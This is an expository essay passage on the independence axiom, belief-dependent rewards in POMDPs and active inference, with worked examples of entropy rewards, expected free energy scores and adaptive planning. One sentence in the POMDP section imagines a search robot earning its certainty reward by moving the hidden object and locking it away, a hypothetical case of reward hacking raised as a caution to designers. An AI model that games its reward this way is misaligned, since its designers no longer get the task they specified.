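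*On The Independence Axiom* argues the opposite by analogy with geometry. For two thousand years mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky dropped it and found a geometry just as consistent as Euclid's. The essay treats independence as the same kind of optional assumption. The comparison shows that dropping the axiom needn't lead to contradiction, which Machina's work had already made clear, but it doesn't show which geometry suits a given agent. Flat geometry, the counterpart of assuming independence, is often good enough when an agent's beliefs change only a little, but a gene test that takes her from 50% to certainty is a large change.

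### Rewards for beliefs

Researchers who design artificial agents face the same choice when they want an agent to find something out. Their standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step the world is in a hidden state s, the agent takes an action a, the state may change, and the agent receives an observation o that depends on the new state. It also earns a reward r(s,a). The agent can't see s, so it keeps a belief state b and updates it by Bayes' rule:

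b′(s′) = O(s′,a,o) Σ T(s,a,s′)b(s) / P(o | a,b).

Here T is the probability that action a turns state s into s′, and O is the probability of observation o in the new state. The updated belief contains everything in the agent's history that helps predict the future. We can therefore treat the belief as the state of a larger problem in which nothing is hidden.

In an ordinary POMDP, the reward for having belief b and taking action a is the average Σ b(s)r(s,a), which is linear in b, so the agent gathers information only to earn more reward later. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) removes this restriction by allowing the reward to be any function ρ(b,a) of the belief and the action. In its surveillance example, a robot that has to know where an object is hidden can succeed without ever seeing it, by checking every other place, so no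 reward that depends only on the state and action describes its task. The designer could write the robot's whole history into the state, but the number of states would grow enormously. Araya-López and colleagues acknowledge the view that information is only ever a means to an end, but reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, because nobody knows yet what will be discovered.

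A natural reward is minus the entropy of the belief, plus a constant that makes the reward 0 under complete ignorance. Suppose an object is in one of four rooms, each equally likely, and the robot can check one room an hour. Its reward in bits is 2 when it is certain, 1 when two rooms remain, 0.415 when three remain and 0 at the start. After one hour, it has a 1/4 chance of having found the object, so its expected reward is 0.811. After two hours, the expected reward is 1.5. After three hours, it is 2, because the robot knows where the object is even if all three rooms were empty. The expected rewards over the three hours add up to 4.311.

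We get the same total by working backwards. If the first room is empty, the robot earns 0.415 and can expect another 3.333 over the next two hours. If it finds the object at once, it earns 2 in each of the three hours. A quarter of 6 plus three quarters of 3.748 is 4.311. In general, with n steps to go, the best value is

Vₙ(b) = max over a of [ρ(b,a) + γ Σ P(o | a,b)Vₙ₋₁(b′)],

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

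This robot violates one-stage independence, as the person with the covered coin does, but it satisfies independence over *sequences* of belief states and actions. Each sequence has a fixed total reward, and a plan's value is the sum of these totals weighted by the sequences' probabilities. The sum is linear in those probabilities even when ρ is sharply curved. Because of this linearity, the backward calculation still works, but the model can't describe an agent who cares about rewards that other sequences would have brought, unless the designer adds more to the state.

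The curvature of ρ makes the arithmetic harder. With ordinary rewards, the best value at each belief is the highest of a set of planes, and the usual algorithms depend on this. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value function stays convex if ρ is convex, and they approximate ρ from below by planes that touch it at chosen beliefs. Each plane is in effect one of Machina's local utility functions. The existing algorithms then need only small changes, and the error has a known bound, even for minus entropy, whose slope is infinite at certainty. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) extends the approach to methods that sample possible futures instead of computing them all.

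A designer should be careful with such a reward, though, because the robot's actions can change the hidden state. The robot can't decide to be certain, since Bayes' rule fixes its beliefs, but if it could drag the object into room 1 and lock the door, that would earn the reward as well as searching would.

### A preferred distribution in place of utilities

*Active inference*, a theory of perception and action that comes from neuroscience, departs further from expected utility. Its agents don't have a utility for each outcome. They have a *preferred distribution* C, which says how often each state or observation ought to occur, and they choose actions whose predicted results resemble it. The usual measure of the difference between the predicted distribution Q and the preferred one is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

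D(Q‖C) = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s)/C(s)],

which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. In problems where the agent can see the state, this is the whole of the *expected free energy* G, the score that the agent tries to make as low as possible. When the state is hidden, Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, gives the score of an action a as

G(a) = Σ Q(s | a)H[P(o | s)] + D(Q(s | a)‖C(s)).

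The first term, *ambiguity*, is the average entropy H of the observations that each state would produce, so the agent avoids states where it would see only noise. The second term is called *risk*.

Suppose there is no ambiguity, and the preferred distribution C gives the first of two outcomes a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. The score is then the average of −ln C(s), which measures how far the outcomes fall short of the preference, minus the entropy of the prediction.

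| Probability of the first outcome | Average of −ln C(s) | Entropy | Score G (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 | 0.441 | 0.325 | 0.116 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| 0 | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |

The agent prefers the first outcome for sure to the second for sure. By independence, it should keep that preference when each option is mixed with the first outcome, with a weight of 0.7 on the added outcome. Mixing leaves the first option unchanged and turns the second into a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the first outcome and a 0.3 chance of the second. But the sure outcome scores 0.357 and the lottery scores 0, and lower scores are better, so the agent prefers the lottery. It therefore prefers the lottery to both of its prizes, which no expected utility maximiser could do.

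The column of averages is linear in the probabilities, so on its own it would describe an expected utility maximiser with utility ln C(s). Ambiguity is also linear, because each state contributes a fixed amount. The violation comes entirely from the entropy of the prediction. The robot's reward makes it dislike an unresolved mixture of rooms, whereas entropy makes this agent, like the parent who tosses a coin for the car, prefer a mixture to either of its parts.

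Another way of writing the score makes this less strange. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024), which defines risk over observations, shows that the score equals minus the expected information gain, minus the average of ln C over the observations. An agent that sees the outcome of a lottery gains exactly as much information as it lacked beforehand, so it gets credit for resolving uncertainty it created by choosing the lottery. If the hidden state is already settled, as with a coin under a cup, looking can't create uncertainty about it. All the signals then start from the same prior, and the information gain is a plain average over the beliefs they may produce. Valuing information this way therefore violates independence only when the agent's action also affects how uncertain the state is.

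### Is expected utility a special case?

Supporters of active inference often say that it contains expected utility theory. According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), the score reduces to information gain if we ignore the agent's preferences, and to expected utility if we remove the intrinsic value of information. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) also lists Bayesian decision theory as a special case. The algebra is correct, but it shows only that an agent satisfies independence once we remove the term that makes it violate independence.

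Kuhn doubts the claim on other grounds. Its supporters illustrate it with a T-shaped maze, where a reward is in the left or the right arm, a cue shows which, and the agent has two moves. An agent that enters the wrong arm is punished and can't leave. Supporters had reported that an expected utility maximiser is indifferent to visiting the cue. Kuhn points out that it would visit the cue, because doing so secures 1, while guessing gives an even chance of 1 or −1, which averages 0. In another version the agent can correct a mistake, so guessing brings a total of 2 or 0, and visiting the cue brings 1. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent here, but a risk-averse one prefers to visit the cue. An agent can therefore prefer the cue in either version without valuing information for its own sake.

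In Kuhn's example, a paraglider chooses between paths up two mountains. The first path leads to a height of 1 kilometre with probability 0.6, and the second to 1.5 kilometres with probability 0.4. Otherwise she falls into a chasm, which counts as a height of 0. Both paths have the same average height and the same entropy, so an active inference agent whose preferred distribution depends only on height in the standard way is indifferent between them. A cautious expected utility maximiser takes the safer path, and a bold one takes the riskier path. The two theories could agree if the preferred distribution reflected each agent's own utilities, but Kuhn thinks this would fit badly with the physical principles from which active inference starts.

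Kuhn also finds a closer connection between expected utility and active inference. In fully observed problems, an expected utility maximiser behaves like an active inference agent if it is penalised for deliberating, meaning for moving its probabilities away from their starting values. When the state is hidden, the two agents' scores differ by a term for the entropy of the observations. The comparison suggests a more charitable reading of the preference for the 0.7/0.3 lottery. If these are the chances when the agent does nothing, and changing them takes effort, the agent may prefer the lottery just to save effort. An observer who left that effort out of the outcomes would see a violation of independence, as with the student who found thinking about schools hard work.

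The score itself is still in dispute. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) argues that expected free energy, however it is defined, isn't a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so an algorithm isn't guaranteed to improve it at every update. The paper replaces it with a divergence over future states. That would provide the guarantee, but the agent would still violate the independence axiom, because the violation comes from the divergence.

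### Plans that respond to what happens

The standard form of active inference also has the weakness of scoring only fixed sequences of actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a short route with an obstacle on either the left or the right. The plans "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" may each fail. "Enter, then take whichever side is open" always works, but it isn't a fixed sequence, so the agent never considers it and may take a longer route instead. Planning again after each observation doesn't solve this, because the agent has to decide whether to enter before it sees the obstacle.

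*Sophisticated inference* is a version that considers such plans. It searches a tree of possible observations and scores each later action using the belief the agent would have by then. This also changes how the agent's choices relate to the axioms. Suppose an agent with the 0.7/0.3 preference receives one of the two outcomes, drawn with those probabilities. In a second period, it can keep that outcome or accept a penalty of 0.1 to draw again with the same probabilities.

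| Score for the second period | Keep | Draw again |
|---|---|---|
| From the start, using overall probabilities | 0 | 0.1 |
| After drawing the first outcome | 0.357 | 0.1 |
| After drawing the second outcome | 1.204 | 0.1 |
| From the start, averaging the scores after the draw | 0.611 | 0.1 |

The standard agent plans to keep its outcome, because the overall probabilities are already perfect. If it scores its options afresh after the draw, it draws again whatever it got. It satisfies reduction, since only the overall probabilities count, but violates two-stage independence. The sophisticated agent averages the scores it would have after the draw, so it intends from the start to draw again, and does so. It satisfies two-stage independence but violates reduction, like the robot looking for the object. Its score at each step depends only on its belief and action, so the score is a belief-dependent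 reward of the kind Araya-López and colleagues proposed. One-stage independence still fails for both agents within a single draw.

*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) similarly concludes that a planner can calculate backward over more than one step with the recursive score, but not always with the standard one. The paper also reports a 2023 result by Da Costa and colleagues that, in the limit of ever sharper preferences, the recursive method maximises reward over any finite number of steps, while the standard method is guaranteed to do so only over one. Sharper preferences also shrink the violation of independence. If we multiply the difference in ln C between the two outcomes by ten, the preferred distribution gives the first outcome a probability of 99.98%, and the agent's favourite lottery is almost certain to produce that outcome.

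Tree search may not be essential. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that most existing methods rely on specialised search procedures, although in the underlying theory plans should come from the same kind of inference as beliefs. Nuijten and de Vries show how such inference can represent plans that respond to events, provided the agent's model lets future actions depend on future states. They test this in a maze where visiting a cue shows the agent which of two places is the goal but then moves it to a random spot. The right place earns 1, the wrong one −1 and a safe exit 0.33. The only methods that solved the maze were those that both sought information and let later moves depend on where the agent landed. The methods without a term for information ignored the cue. As in Kuhn's T-maze, though, an expected utility maximiser that planned over its belief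 states would visit the cue without such a term, because reaching the goal earns more than the safe exit.
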